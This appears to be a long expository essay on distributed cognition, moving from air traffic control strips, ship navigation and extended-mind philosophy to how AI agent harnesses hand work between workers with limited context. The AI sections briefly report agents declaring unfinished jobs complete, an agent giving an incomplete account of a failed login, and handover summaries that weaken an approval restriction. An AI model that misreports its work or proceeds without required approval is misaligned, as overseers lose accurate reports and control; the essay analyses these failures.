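Maastricht is a poor test of whether Paris could do without paper strips, because its traffic was much simpler. A position there covered at most three sectors, with one-way routes that crossed at a single point, and aircraft passed through in two to five minutes. A position at Athis-Mons could cover up to 11 sectors, with two-way traffic and as many as a dozen crossings in each, and aircraft stayed for 25 minutes or more on average. Controllers who have to remember a plan for 20 minutes have more use for strips than Maastricht's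 controllers, who could mostly react to what the radar showed them.

Mackay didn't measure safety either. Her observations show that controllers used the strips for many things the early electronic versions didn't support, but not that accidents or close calls became more likely without them. Paper strips can also go missing. A student at one centre was too busy to deal with a strip, put it in his pocket and then couldn't remember where it was. In the control towers, where controllers sometimes threw strips to one another, one fell on the floor and the person it was meant for didn't notice immediately, though the radar still showed the aircraft.

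*The Use of Flight Progress Strips While Working Live Traffic* (Durso, Batsakes and colleagues, 2004) was the first study to count how controllers used paper strips with real traffic. The pattern was much the same in many situations, but some uses varied with the aircraft's altitude, the number of staff or the way a team cooperated. Designers can use these counts to decide which functions to provide first, but not to predict how well people will manage without the others, since a controller who underlines an altitude 50 times a day might do just as well with another way of recording it. To find out, researchers would have to give the same controllers the same traffic with and without paper, and measure how many conflicts they missed and how quickly a colleague could take over.

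Mackay proposed keeping the paper strips and connecting them to the computer. *Strip-TIC* describes a working French system of this kind. Controllers write on real strips with a digital pen, while cameras track the strips and projectors add information to them. The designers kept paper partly because earlier attempts to replace it in France had not proved efficient. They used the system in workshops with controllers, not to run a busy sector.

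Many control centres have since moved to electronic strips or to radar displays that work without strips, although some American control towers were still using paper in 2025. The complaint at Maastricht was about software that arranged the strips instead of leaving that to the controllers, so it doesn't apply to an electronic strip that stays where a controller drags it, on a screen that both people can see.

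### Vehicles with nobody to call

Automation can remove the talk that colleagues overhear. On the Bakerloo line, the controller had to speak to a driver to change what a train did, and the assistant heard half of the conversation. If a computer drives the train, the controller can type a command instead. A colleague may hear the typing but won't learn from it which train is turning back. In one of London's later control rooms, staff saw the railway only on computer screens and operated it with keyboards and mice. Researchers who studied an automatically controlled urban railway found that controllers still adapted their commands to what nearby colleagues were doing, so the staff still depended on each other but had lost some of their ways of keeping in touch.

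Staff at remote centres for driverless cars don't even have to share a room. One person might view a street through a car's cameras, answer its request for help and then move on to a car somewhere else. That person can't see beyond the cameras' view and doesn't know what a colleague in another city has just seen on the same street.

Suppose a power cut darkens the traffic lights in part of a city, and 40 cars ask for help within a few seconds. If five people each take 30 seconds per request, the last cars wait four minutes. If the five work alone, each might think that a single light has broken. If they share a room, somebody would probably say "the lights are out" within the first 30 seconds, and a supervisor could start treating the 40 requests as one problem.

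Control room staff can spot a cluster of requests even if they work in different buildings. Voice loops already connect control rooms on different continents, and a map of every open request would show the cluster at a glance. Both would need mission control's practice of keeping detailed talk on one channel and short reports on another, or staff would spend too much of an emergency listening to each other.

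Sharing an answer also spreads any mistake in it. If the first person misreads a camera image and wrongly decides that the junctions are safe to cross, the supervisor who applies that decision to every car will cause 40 errors. The two controllers who estimated the hydraulic leak separately took only moments to compare their figures. Similarly, a second person could check a different car's cameras before the supervisor releases the rest.

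## Is the crew really thinking, and what does the theory explain?

A supervisor who realises that one power cut caused 40 calls from driverless cars relies on what several colleagues have seen. Calling such a group a thinking system could mean that tools and colleagues affect what each person can do, that the group processes information in ways no single member does, or that the group itself has cognition. These claims need different kinds of evidence.

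Experiments can show that tools and colleagues matter. Wolfert's pilots, for example, prevented far more hard landings when their stick moved with their colleague's.

There is less evidence about groups, but it supports the same conclusion. Hutchins made his simulated crews more biased by changing only how they communicated. Zhang and Patel (2006), in *Distributed cognition, representation, and affordance*, cite a 1998 experiment in which two people did better or worse than one, depending on how the knowledge was divided between them. Results like these count against the view that members' abilities alone determine how well a group does. But anyone who knew the members of a simulated crew and the links between them could have predicted its behaviour, because Hutchins's computer worked it out from those.

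None of this shows that a group has cognition of its own. An experimenter can measure how quickly a crew finds its position, but somebody must first decide whether finding a position that way counts as thinking. Zhang and Patel take no side. They say that to study how such a system behaves, it is usually enough to know where the information is and how it moves.

### Notebooks, pencils and charts

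In *The Extended Mind*, the philosophers Clark and Chalmers (1998) give the best-known argument that the mind extends beyond the head. They argue that if part of the world does a job we would readily call cognitive were it done inside someone's head, then that part of the world is part of the cognitive process.

Clark and Chalmers give the example of the video game Tetris, in which players turn falling shapes to fit into gaps. Turning a shape by 90 degrees on the screen takes about 300 milliseconds, including the time to choose the button, while imagining the turn takes about 1,000. Players often press the button to find out whether a shape will fit, as well as to position it. If a brain implant turned the shape, we would probably call that part of the player's thinking, and Clark and Chalmers see no good reason to treat the button differently.

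Clark and Chalmers make the same argument about memory. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes the address of a museum in a notebook that he always carries. Inga remembers the address. Both go to the museum on 53rd Street. The notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so Clark and Chalmers say that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked it up.

Adams and Aizawa reply in *Defending the Bounds of Cognition* that close interaction between two things doesn't make one part of the other. They open with a joke about a pencil that thinks two and two make four because a mathematician is using it. They also point out that a nerve makes a muscle contract but isn't part of the muscle. By the same reasoning, the chart may not be part of the plotter's thinking, even if the plotter can't work without it.

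Adams and Aizawa also propose that a process is cognitive only if at least some of its content gets its meaning from something other than convention. The digits 047 in a bearing log stand for a direction because navigators have agreed to write directions that way. A sailor's thought of a lighthouse can't get its meaning like this, since nobody can pick out the right neurons and agree on what they will stand for.

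This condition rules out the log on its own, but it doesn't clearly rule out the crew. A bearing passes through several sailors' heads on its way to the chart, and Adams and Aizawa leave open how much of a process must have meaning of this kind. To rule out the crew, they must also claim that brains work on different principles from tools and from people using tools. They present this as a matter of evidence. Piredda (2017) notes in *The Mark of the Cognitive and the Coupling-Constitution Fallacy* that they accept that extended cognition is logically possible.

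Some of Adams and Aizawa's evidence is out of date. They listed personal computers and mobile phones among the devices that could not process language or recognise faces in varied conditions, and both now can. They could answer that the machines do these things differently from people, but they would then have to say which differences matter, and they admit that psychology has no well-established theory of what makes a process cognitive.

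In *Cognitive Spread*, Zed Adams (not the Fred Adams who wrote with Aizawa) and Maher deny that the main argument for the extended mind rests on a fallacy. But they add a demanding condition, that the system as a whole must take responsibility for what its representations mean. A crew that sees an oversized triangle on the chart and takes the bearings again comes closer to meeting this condition than a notebook does, although it is still a particular sailor who notices it and objects.

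Otto's notebook is a poor model for a crew. According to Adams and Aizawa, one of Clark's conditions for counting something as part of a person's mind is that the person accepts its information more or less automatically. Clark says other people's opinions normally fail this test. Good crews deliberately check information before accepting it. Pilots compare the speed card with both dials, and a plotter who trusted every reported bearing like his own memory would miss errors that the team depends on him to catch.

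Even if Otto's mind includes his notebook, it doesn't follow that a crew has a mind. *The Extended Mind* allows, in principle, that one person's mental states could partly consist of another's, but that would enlarge a person's mind rather than create a new one for the group. According to *Socially distributed cognitive agency* (Kiverstein and Newsome, 2012), Clark holds that an extended system always has a biological organism at its centre, while Hutchins holds that cultural practices organise much of our thinking.

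### Cognition without a group mind

The philosopher of science Ronald Giere accepts that the navigation team and its instruments form one cognitive system, but not that the system has a mind. People ordinarily say that only creatures with brains have minds, and Giere, in *Scientific Cognition as Distributed Cognition*, is content to keep that usage. He thinks scientists can still extend the technical term "cognition" to charts and instruments, because this wider use explains what such different objects have in common.

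Critics ask where a system like this would end. Giere had studied a particle accelerator in Indiana that ran on electricity from coal mined in the western United States, and he did not want to include the mines. He includes whatever affects the particular result and leaves out whatever only makes it possible to get a result at all. On a ship, this rule would include the gyrocompass, because a 3-degree error in it moves the fix, but not the fuel for the generator that powers it. It would also include the surveyors' measurements, because a lighthouse misplaced on the chart moves the fix too.

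Giere is more cautious about knowledge. The sociologist Karin Knorr-Cetina studied physics experiments with hundreds of participants and concluded that the experiment itself, rather than any physicist, produced the knowledge. Giere sees no need for a new kind of knower. On his view, we can say that the experiments indicate a result, which individual physicists can then come to know in the ordinary way. *Science as socially distributed cognition* calls his position the more cautious reading of the approach because it can leave agency with individuals.

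The take-off accident at Melbourne shows why this distinction is useful. The right weight was in the aircraft's flight computer the whole time, but the pilots were using speeds for an aircraft 100 tonnes lighter and nobody aboard realised it. It would therefore be misleading to say that the cockpit knew the weight. On Giere's account, the cockpit contained the information, but no pilot used it.

In *The Problem of Agency in Scientific Distributed Cognitive Systems* (2004), Giere writes that whether to extend notions such as mind to groups is "not a straightforward factual question" but a matter of which theory best helps us understand science and technology. By that standard he makes a good case against extending them, at least for accident investigators, who need to know both where the correct figure was and who could have acted on it.

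### Too much cognitive science, or too little?

Button (1997), in a review of *Cognition in the Wild*, thought it was really two books. He admired the one about navigators and doubted that anyone who couldn't navigate could have written it. He objected to the cognitive science around it, arguing that the description of the team's work would be just as convincing without it.

Button pointed out that sociologists already had explanations of how people with different jobs coordinate. Talcott Parsons appealed to shared rules and norms. Harold Garfinkel thought that people design their actions so that others can see and report what they are doing. Button asked what anyone gains by describing a ship's social organisation as the architecture of a computer. He also thought that the computational model was wrong about individual minds, so applying it to groups would extend the mistake.

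He has a point about much of the fieldwork. The Bakerloo line controllers talked so that their colleagues would overhear, and one can understand this without thinking of the control room as a computer. His objection is weaker against the analysis of errors. Suppose two pilots carefully compare their speed bugs and find that they match, but both bugs were set from a booklet opened at the wrong weight. To explain why the check can't reveal the error, one has to ask what the bugs represent and where both settings came from. A description of two conscientious pilots doing their check could easily leave out these questions about representations, though asking them doesn't require believing that the cockpit has a mind.

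Bruno Latour, writing in the same symposium as Keller and Bazerman, thought Hutchins had kept too much of the mind in his theory. He was delighted that Hutchins had moved thinking out of people's heads, but complained that distribution "does not go all the way", because Hutchins still put cognitive skills on one side and the world on the other. Hutchins had written that a sailor might identify a landmark by matching the chart directly to the world. Latour replied that the match was not direct at all. The landmarks at the tip of Point Loma, by the entrance to San Diego harbour, were there because of the map, he argued, and the same body of engineers and mapmakers was responsible for both.

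Latour also found Hutchins vague about what people contribute. The book calls them the "glue" that holds the hardware together and a "tissue" that coordinates it, and Latour wanted to know what kinds of coordination these words covered.

The request is fair, and he is right that people have arranged parts of the harbour for navigators. But towns build water towers to store water, not to guide ships, and the sailor taking a bearing on one still has to pick it out from the others. It would also be hard to explain the *McCain* collision without saying what particular sailors had and hadn't learned about the steering console.

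### Oranges, rings and cups of coffee

A controlled experiment can test whether the vocabulary of representations predicts anything. Zhang and Norman (1994), in *Representations in Distributed Cognitive Tasks*, took a puzzle called the Tower of Hanoi and made three versions with the same rules and the same possible moves. Each had a small, a medium and a large object, which students moved between three places under these rules:

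1. Move only one object at a time.
2. Move an object only to a place where it will be the largest.
3. Move an object only if it is the largest in its present place.

With oranges on plates, the students had to remember all three rules. With rings on poles, they didn't need to remember the third, because they couldn't take a ring off while another was on top of it. The last version used full cups of coffee. Putting a small cup on a larger one would spill the coffee, and the students couldn't move a cup with another on top of it, so they had to remember only the first rule.

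Eighteen students at the University of California, San Diego, solved all three versions in random order. *The Interaction of Internal and External Representations in a Problem Solving Task* (Zhang, 1991) gives the averages for what appears to be the same experiment. The shortest solution takes seven moves.

| Version | Rules to remember | Time | Moves | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oranges | 3 | 131 seconds | 19.7 | 1.4 |
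| Rings | 2 | 83 seconds | 14.0 | 0.61 |
| Coffee | 1 | 54 seconds | 11.4 | 0.22 |

The students were clearly faster with the coffee than with the oranges. With 18 students, the differences in time between neighbouring rows were not statistically significant, but the students made significantly fewer errors with the rings than with the oranges. Every error broke a rule they had to remember.

Zhang and Norman suggest two reasons. Students could check some of the rules by looking, which left more of their memory free for planning. The cups may also have led students to a good strategy, getting the smallest object to its destination first. Students did this in 16 of the 18 coffee games, but in only 11 with the oranges and 10 with the rings.

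Two further experiments, with 24 students each, varied the number of rules. To compare longer and shorter puzzles, Zhang divided the solution times by the number of moves in the shortest solution. With three rules, students took 21.5 seconds per move if they had to remember them all and 9 seconds if two were built into the objects. A fourth rule, which ruled out some of the possible arrangements, slowed students down only when it was built into the objects. With all four rules to remember, they took 18.5 seconds per move, not significantly different from 21.5, and wasted fewer moves. Zhang and Norman think that these students had too much to remember to plan ahead, so having fewer choices helped them.

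Putting information into the objects doesn't always help. In a last experiment, 36 students each solved three versions of a puzzle that required knowing how three pieces ranked. In one version they could see the order from the pieces' sizes, and in another they had to remember that red outranked green and green outranked yellow. Solution times for these two versions did not differ significantly, perhaps because three colours are easy to remember. The third version showed the order by position, which worked better than showing it by size.

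The experiments answer part of Button's objection. To the students, these were different puzzles. Zhang and Norman could see that they were the same problem, and predict which version would be easiest, only by separating the rules from where they were held. But each student worked alone, so the results concern individuals using artifacts, not crews, and Button was mainly asking about the division of labour. To answer him fully, researchers would have to give the same people the same joint task and change only who held or could see each piece of information.

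### Who loses awareness?

Researchers who study pilots and controllers have had a more practical version of this argument about *situation awareness*, their term for understanding what is going on and what is likely to happen next. Many of them use Mica Endsley's model, in which situation awareness is something a person has. *Distributed Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* (Stanton, Stewart and colleagues, 2006) instead proposed a theory based on the interactions between agents, including machines. In *Distributed Situation Awareness*, Stanton says the theory extends ideas from distributed cognition to show how a system might have awareness.

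The dispute sharpened in 2015, when *Broken components versus broken systems* argued that systems, not people, lose situation awareness. It was a reply to a paper by Sidney Dekker, who had questioned the habit of citing lost awareness as a cause of accidents. Endsley reviewed the criticisms of her model that year and concluded that they rested on misunderstandings of it. Wickens (2015), in *Situation Awareness*, agreed with her about the misunderstandings and strongly endorsed the concept's practical value.

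Both descriptions fit Air France 447. The aircraft's computers had rejected the inconsistent speeds, but no message told the pilots this. An investigator using Stanton's approach would look at the missing message, while one using Endsley's would look at what each pilot understood. An investigator who concluded only that the system had lost awareness could overlook that both pilots had the climb displayed in front of them. Concluding only that the pilots had lost awareness would describe the accident more than explain it.

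The two approaches also call for different measurements. An experimenter testing individuals can stop a simulator, blank the screens and ask each person what is happening. Researchers studying the system can trace which person or device held each fact and when it reached somebody else. Suppose two crews of three people each face ten questions, and everyone gets six right. In one crew, all three know the same six facts, while in the other they know all ten between them. The average score is the same, but only in the second crew could a crewmate supply any fact that someone is missing, provided the crewmate speaks up in time.

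The two measurements could settle which approach predicts failures better, though not what "awareness" ought to mean. Researchers could put many crews through the same emergencies, take both measurements before things go wrong, and see which crews miss an altitude or a warning. If the flow of information distinguishes the crews that fail from others with the same individual scores, testing people one at a time leaves out something important. If it adds nothing, there is little reason to speak of a system's awareness. Stanton, Salmon and colleagues (2017) were more conciliatory, concluding in *State-Of-Science* that no one approach suits every problem and that researchers should choose the model that fits theirs.

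### What the first account left out

Much of the evidence about crews still comes from close study of a few cases, and the most famous case is unusual. Bazerman observed that sailors on a Navy bridge have to fit into narrow roles defined by others, whatever their mood or their feelings about their shipmates. Most studies of people working together, in schools or in industry, had looked at looser arrangements with more room for improvisation. Latour thought the strictness made the bridge an especially good place to study thinking, because navigators, unlike shoppers, can't give up on a difficult sum. Both may be right, since the bridge could make thinking easier to observe without being a typical workplace.

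A single case also leaves a lot to interpretation. In *Imagining the Cognitive Life of Things*, Hutchins went back to the *Palau*'s loss of its gyrocompass and criticised his own approach as "oddly disembodied". He had traced the sailors' arithmetic in detail, but it could not explain how they suddenly realised they had left out deviation, the correction for the ship's own magnetism.

He now looked at the plotter's hands. The three lines of position had made a triangle that was much too large. The plotter laid the hoey along one line and turned it slightly clockwise, then did the same with the second. For the third, the plotter began moving the hoey's arm towards 120 degrees on its scale, where a clockwise turn also means a larger number. Within about eight seconds, the plotter had tried a small clockwise change to every line. That suggested all three bearings were too small by a similar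 amount, as they would be if the sailors had left the same correction out of each.

Hutchins found that navigators often worked with lines they hadn't drawn on the chart. They imagined the lines there, traced them with a finger or drew them in the air half a metre above the chart. Only the pencil line was officially part of the job, so a study of the official task would have missed this.

The new explanation is more specific than the old one, but Hutchins already knew what the plotter would discover when he interpreted the plotter's movements. He could not see the final step, from three bearings that were too small to the missing correction, and he fills it in with ordinary association of ideas. His accounts also seem to disagree about when the discovery happened. In an earlier one, the crew leaves out deviation for the first 24 lines of position, and in this one for the first 38. An experiment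 could test the explanation by giving many plotters the same oversized triangle, letting only half of them handle the hoey, and timing how long each group takes to find the missing correction.

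## How can AI workers with limited context share what they know?

The plotter who noticed the missing correction could see earlier lines on the chart. An AI worker that takes over a job partway through knows about the earlier work only if that work is included in its input. *Effective harnesses for long-running agents*, a 2025 post by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, compares this to a software project staffed in shifts, where each engineer arrives with no memory of the previous shift.

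A program usually decides what goes into that input. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls this program the *harness*. It writes the model's prompt, runs the model's tool calls, keeps track of the job and calls the model again. Engineers call a model running in this loop an *agent*.

Long jobs outgrow the context window because everything an agent reads, including test results, adds text. In May 2026, according to *Spine* (2026), about one in four sampled users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had given it a job that would take a person at least eight hours. When the window fills up, the harness can replace the older text with a summary (*compaction*) or start a new worker with an empty window and a handover note. It can also divide the job among several workers from the start. Each method requires choosing what a worker needs to know.

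### Ten minutes each

In 2018, the research organisation Ought had people work under a similar limit to test whether hard intellectual work can be split into pieces that someone can do without knowing about the rest. In the experiment, described in *Solving Math Problems by Relay*, each player spent ten minutes on a programming problem, then passed the code and notes to a new player who had seen none of it. The groups solved some problems, but less efficiently than one person working alone.

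One player recalled opening ten pages of notes that listed everything people had tried but gave no clear next step. Reading them could take the full ten minutes. The player made the most progress when there was a self-contained step. For example, one problem needed a fast way to test whether a number is prime. The player could write that without understanding the whole problem, much as a bearing taker can read a bearing without knowing how to plot it. Bugs were harder to hand over, because finding one often meant understanding both the problem and the code.

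An organiser thought little could be concluded about the larger question, since the problems, the teams or the software might have caused the difficulty. The time limit also matters less to a model, which can read ten pages in seconds, though it would still have to work out what to do next. Ten pages come to perhaps 7,000 *tokens*, the word fragments in which engineers measure text, and would fill less than 4 per cent of a 200,000-token context window.

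### What the crews suggest

Hutchins and the other observers studied people, so the five suggestions below are inferences about AI workers, not findings.

A ship's log and chart keep a record of its position when a sailor goes off watch. By analogy, AI workers should keep the state of a job in files outside any one worker's window. In Anthropic's harness, for example, when someone asks for a copy of the company's chat website, the first agent writes a start-up script, a progress file and a list of more than 200 features, all marked as failing. It also saves the code in Git, a tool that keeps earlier versions. Without such a list, later agents sometimes saw that much of the site existed and declared the job finished. According to AI Engineer (2026), the team stored the list as JSON, a rigid data format, because its models were less likely to overwrite JSON than ordinary formatted text. Anthropic's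 post describes what its engineers found useful but includes no measurement of how much each file contributed.

The speed card prints an aircraft's weight beside its speeds, which suggests that AI workers should store each decision beside the value it depends on. A worker that changes the value can then see which decisions to reconsider. *Contextual Memory Intelligence* (Wedel, 2025) argues that organisations usually record what people decided but not why, though it reports no experiment. Coding agents especially need to record what each decision depends on because their own edits can make the text already in their context window out of date, as *StateTape* (2026) points out.

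The hoey turns three digits back into an angle because the plotter needs an angle to draw a line. An AI worker should probably also pass on its result in the form the next step needs, such as a command that runs the tests instead of a paragraph about testing. Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument from Norman's work on cognitive artifacts in *Externalization in LLM Agents*, a review of memory, reusable skills and communication protocols for AI agents. They say a searchable memory lets a model recognise what it needs instead of recalling it. They avoid the dispute about extended minds and make only the practical point that moving work between an agent and its surroundings affects how well the agent performs.

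Mapmakers and pilots do slow work before the busy period. This suggests that an early AI worker should measure what all later workers will need and record the result with the date. Like an old chart, the result can become outdated without anyone noticing.

Control-room staff often learned about a change without asking. A harness could imitate this by adding a short summary of the current state to every worker's input, since a worker that doesn't know something has changed has no reason to ask about it. *LLM Agents Are Latent Context Managers* (2026) tested a similar idea. At every turn, the harness showed an agent how full its window was and what was in it. The agent could move text into files and later recover it exactly. It solved 38 of 75 tasks, compared with 27 for an agent that compressed its own history. The first agent solved 18 tasks that the second didn't, and the second solved seven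 that the first didn't. If the two methods were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about 4 per cent of the time. The result doesn't show how much the display helped, because the better agent could also recover its old text.

### A library moves its records

Suppose a library has to copy 60,000 members' records to a supplier's new system, and four AI workers do the job in turn. A planning worker measures the data, a programming worker writes the upload program, an address worker adds postal addresses to the records, and an upload worker sends them. When the address worker starts, the shared task record looks like this:

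| Item | Current state | What it depends on | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records per upload | 50 | The supplier's limit of 64 kilobytes; the largest record is 1.2 kilobytes, and 64 ÷ 1.2 = 53 | Log, lines 40–52 |
| Upload program | Version 7 passes all 12 tests | Test records of about 0.8 kilobytes each | Test results for version 7 |
| Postal addresses | Not started | Version 7 of the program | None yet |
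| Uploading real records | Not allowed | Written approval from the library's data officer, who has not given it | Email of 3 March |
| Failed test upload | Failed at 02:01, worked on the second try | Unknown | Log, line 310 |

The address worker also needs instructions. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*, from June 2025, recommends giving each worker an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries. With short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage", one worker had studied the car industry's chip crisis of 2021 while two others duplicated each other's work on supply chains in 2025. Teaching slides from UT Austin set out the same four fields and add a rule for when to stop. The address worker's input therefore contains the task record and these instructions:

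- Objective: add each member's postal address to the exported record.
- Output: a new version of the program, its test results and any changes to the task record.
- Tools and sources: the code, the address file, the log and the supplier's test server.
- Boundaries: do not upload real records; stop and report if the tests still fail after an hour.

The worker can see in the first row that the number of records per upload depends on the size of the largest record. After adding the addresses, it measures the records again and returns:

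- Version 8 passes all 14 tests.
- The largest record is now 1.6 kilobytes. Since 64 ÷ 1.6 = 40, each upload now contains 40 records instead of 50.
- A test upload failed at 02:02 and worked on the second try. Another had failed at 02:01 on a different night. The supplier's server may restart at about 02:00, but this is unconfirmed.
- The data officer has still not approved uploading real records.

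The harness puts these changes into the task record and adds a next step for the upload worker: "Check whether the data officer has approved the upload. If so, send 1,500 uploads of 40 records each, and avoid 02:00." It keeps facts it can record itself, such as the version number and test results, separate from the address worker's guess about the server. A sample handover in *Handoff Debt* (2026), a study of coding agents that take over interrupted jobs, separates them in the same way. It lists the changed files and the latest test result first, then the previous agent's understanding of the problem, its remaining doubts and its advice.

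Suppose instead that the programming worker had left only this summary: "The upload program passes its tests. It sends 50 records at a time to stay within the supplier's limit. The addresses still need adding, and we are sorting out approval with the data officer." The summary is accurate, but it would give the address worker no reason to connect addresses with the number of records per upload. Once the addresses were added, 50 of the largest records would come to 80 kilobytes, well over the limit. The tests would still pass because they use short records, which would be only about 1.2 kilobytes each with addresses, or 60 kilobytes for 50. The program would fail only on real uploads with many long records, and the upload worker would have to find a fault that two earlier workers had created together.

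"Sorting out approval" also sounds like a formality, so the upload worker might go ahead without it. The summary leaves out the failure at 02:01 because the programming worker didn't know what it meant. The address worker would then have only one odd failure to report and nothing to compare it with.

The task record avoids these problems only if workers keep it up to date. A wrong measurement in it would mislead every later worker, and the record would omit any dependency that no worker had noticed.

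### What summaries lose

Experiments have produced failures like the last two. In *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026), researchers gave one agent a firm restriction and varied how the handover described it to the next. Some versions shortened the restriction, and others put a deadline first or mentioned a similar case that somebody had approved. In one condition, the summary left an approval for a later agent to resolve. A separate model classified 28.3 per cent of the 120 handovers in this condition as having lost part of the state of the work. The exact figure depends on that model's classifications, but a restriction is a poor safeguard if handovers weaken it even occasionally.

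*Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) used chains of agents that had to discover a rule the researchers already knew. When a rule took several agents to work out, the early ones had observations they couldn't yet interpret. They left these out of their notes, so later agents couldn't combine them with their own, as the address worker did with the two failed uploads. The paper recommends keeping the raw record outside the context window and giving it to whoever writes the next summary. If that is impossible, it recommends a longer summary. Giving the writer more elaborate instructions doesn't replace either.

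Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a service built around a similar idea. A permanent log of everything that happens in a session stays outside the context window, and the harness can fetch any part of it, such as the events just before a mistake. Anthropic keeps the full log because it is hard to know in advance which details later steps will need. The log is easy to store, but a worker has to know where to look. The library's task record helps by pointing to line 310.

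### Files or messages

Workers that run at the same time also have to tell one another about changes. One of the two methods in *Silo-Bench* (2026), a test environment for groups of agents, is broadcasting, which sends every message to everyone. If ten workers each send 500 tokens a round, each receives 4,500 tokens a round. After 20 rounds, each has received 90,000 tokens, almost half of a 200,000-token context window, and perhaps most of them are irrelevant. Mission control avoided this problem with separate voice loops.

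The alternative is a shared file store that any agent can read and change. This uses less of the context window, but an agent doesn't learn about a change until it checks the file. In *Silo-Bench*, if two agents write to the same file, the later version replaces the earlier one. Suppose two workers open the library's task record while it gives 50 records per upload. The address worker changes this to 40 and saves the file. The other worker then adds a new test result to its copy and saves it, changing the 40 back to 50. Letting workers change single entries would prevent this, as would rejecting any save based on an old version.

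In Anthropic's research system, workers can save long results as files and send the lead agent only a short reference, so the results don't get distorted as they pass through other agents' summaries. The company compares this distortion to the "game of telephone".

### One worker or many

Dividing a task may not be worthwhile, but it helped with research questions in Anthropic's internal tests, where a lead agent with several workers did 90.2 per cent better than a single agent using the same model as the lead. For instance, the team found all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, while the single agent searched slowly and failed.

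But the teams also did far more computing. In Anthropic's data, multi-agent systems used nearly four times as many tokens as single agents (about 15 times as many as ordinary chats, compared with about four times for single agents). On a separate test of finding obscure information, token use alone explained 80 per cent of the variation in performance. Some of the teams' advantage may therefore have come from doing more work rather than from dividing it.

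*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) gave a single agent and teams of agents the same number of tokens for thinking, then compared them on questions that required several linked steps of reasoning. Across three families of models and five kinds of team, the single agent did as well or better, unless its ability to use its context had deteriorated too far. This is strong evidence against dividing a question that one worker can handle within its context, though answering a question is a much shorter task than building a program.

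For longer jobs, much depends on how many parts can go ahead at once. Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, apply *Amdahl's law*, a rule from computer engineering. If a fraction *p* of the work can run in parallel and there are *s* workers, then:

greatest possible speed-up = 1 ÷ [(1 − *p*) + *p* ÷ *s*]

With five workers, the maximum speedup is about 3.6 times if 90 per cent of the work can run in parallel, 1.7 times if half can, and 1.2 times if only 20 per cent can. The researchers gave teams of one to five agents 20 programming subtasks and varied how many depended on others. Teams gained most when the subtasks were independent and almost nothing when most had to be done in sequence. Even with mostly independent subtasks, teams generally fell short of the limit, although the researchers had assigned the work in advance. These results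 concern speed, not code quality.

*When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (November 2026) compared the quality of whole software projects built by teams of agents and by single agents. Teams scored slightly lower on a group of tasks called NL2Repo. On two harder projects, teams using Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher but cost much more.

| Task | One agent's score | Team's score | Cost |
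|---|---|---|---|
| NL2Repo, average | 94.4 | 90.5 | Roughly similar |
| Delta | 78.4 | 81.3 | $94 for one agent, $217 for the team |
| Solar | 81.3 | 91.5 | $102 for one agent, $167 for the team |

The team's extra 2.9 points on Delta cost $123, and its extra 10.2 points on Solar cost $65. The single agent also tended to stop early, which may inflate the teams' advantage. In a similar test with Codex, researchers kept a single agent working on Solar, and it finished ahead of the team. Teams lost more than single agents when an edit broke other code that depended on it. On one task, clearing a single agent's context closed most of the gap with the team. This suggests that part of the team's advantage on that task came from fresh context windows, which a single agent can also have if its handover notes are good.

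Dividing the work makes more sense when the material won't fit in one context window. Suppose a job involves reading ten documents of 60,000 tokens each. One worker would have to read 600,000 tokens, but ten workers could read one document each and send a coordinator 1,000 tokens apiece. As *Subagents vs Agent Skills* (2026) explains, this uses more tokens in total but shortens the longest text any worker has to handle, which helps because models reason less well over long texts. *Recursive Agent Harnesses* (2026) tested such a design on questions about long collections of entries. A parent agent wrote a program that gave each entry to a separate agent. With the same underlying model, this did better than a single coding agent at every length tested, up to 4 million tokens. The single agent had searched for text patterns, which missed much of what the entries meant.

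### When a longer window is enough

Better models can make a handover unnecessary. In a 2026 post, Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish work too soon when it seemed to be near the end of its context window. Summarising didn't fix this, so the engineers started fresh agents with written handovers. Claude Opus 4.5 no longer had the problem, and in *Scaling Managed Agents* the company calls the restarts "dead weight". The engineers had also split the work of building an application into stages. With Claude Opus 4.6 they removed the stages, and the building agent worked coherently for more than two hours. They kept a separate planning agent because the applications had fewer features without one.

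*An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) varied the context window from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens and found that the benefit of managing context depends on the size of the window and the strength of the model. A summary that helps one model may leave out details another needs. A window large enough for the whole job can lead to very long prompts. In *AgenticSTS* (2026), two game-playing agents re-sent their entire history with each decision, and their prompts grew from about 9,000 tokens to 500,000 in a single run. *Spine* proposes a compromise in which one agent opens a subtask, submits its result and then returns to the main task, so it can keep its context organised without the overhead of extra agents.

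A single worker is therefore the better choice when the relevant material fits in its context window, the model can still use that much material well, and the parts of the job depend closely on one another. The library's job probably qualifies. The code, the log and the address rules might take up only 50,000 tokens. The 60,000 records would come to roughly 15 million, but the upload program handles them, so no worker has to read them all. One worker could have remembered the failure at 02:01 and known why it had chosen 50 records per upload. But if the data officer's approval arrived a week after that worker's session had ended, the next worker would still need the task record.

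## Can AI workers check one another as a crew does?

Suppose the library asks a fifth worker to check the figure of 40 records per upload. If that worker sees only the task record, it can confirm that 64 ÷ 1.6 is 40, but it can't tell whether the largest record is 1.6 kilobytes unless it measures the records itself.

On the ships, people caught a mistake when they had access to it, knew how to do the work, had attention to spare and looked at it from a different perspective. Their checks also had to be independent, since a faulty gyrocompass misled everyone who used it. Copies of one AI model start with the knowledge to do each other's jobs, whereas sailors gained it over years as they moved up from taking sights to plotting on the chart. But because the copies share one model, they may all make the same mistake.

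### What a checker can see

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied more than 200 transcripts from seven systems of cooperating agents and sorted the failures into 14 types. In one transcript, a supervising agent told a second agent to log in to a phone app with an email address. The second agent looked up the app's instructions, which gave the phone number as the username. It tried the email address anyway, then reported only that the login had failed. The supervisor hadn't seen the instructions and didn't ask about them.

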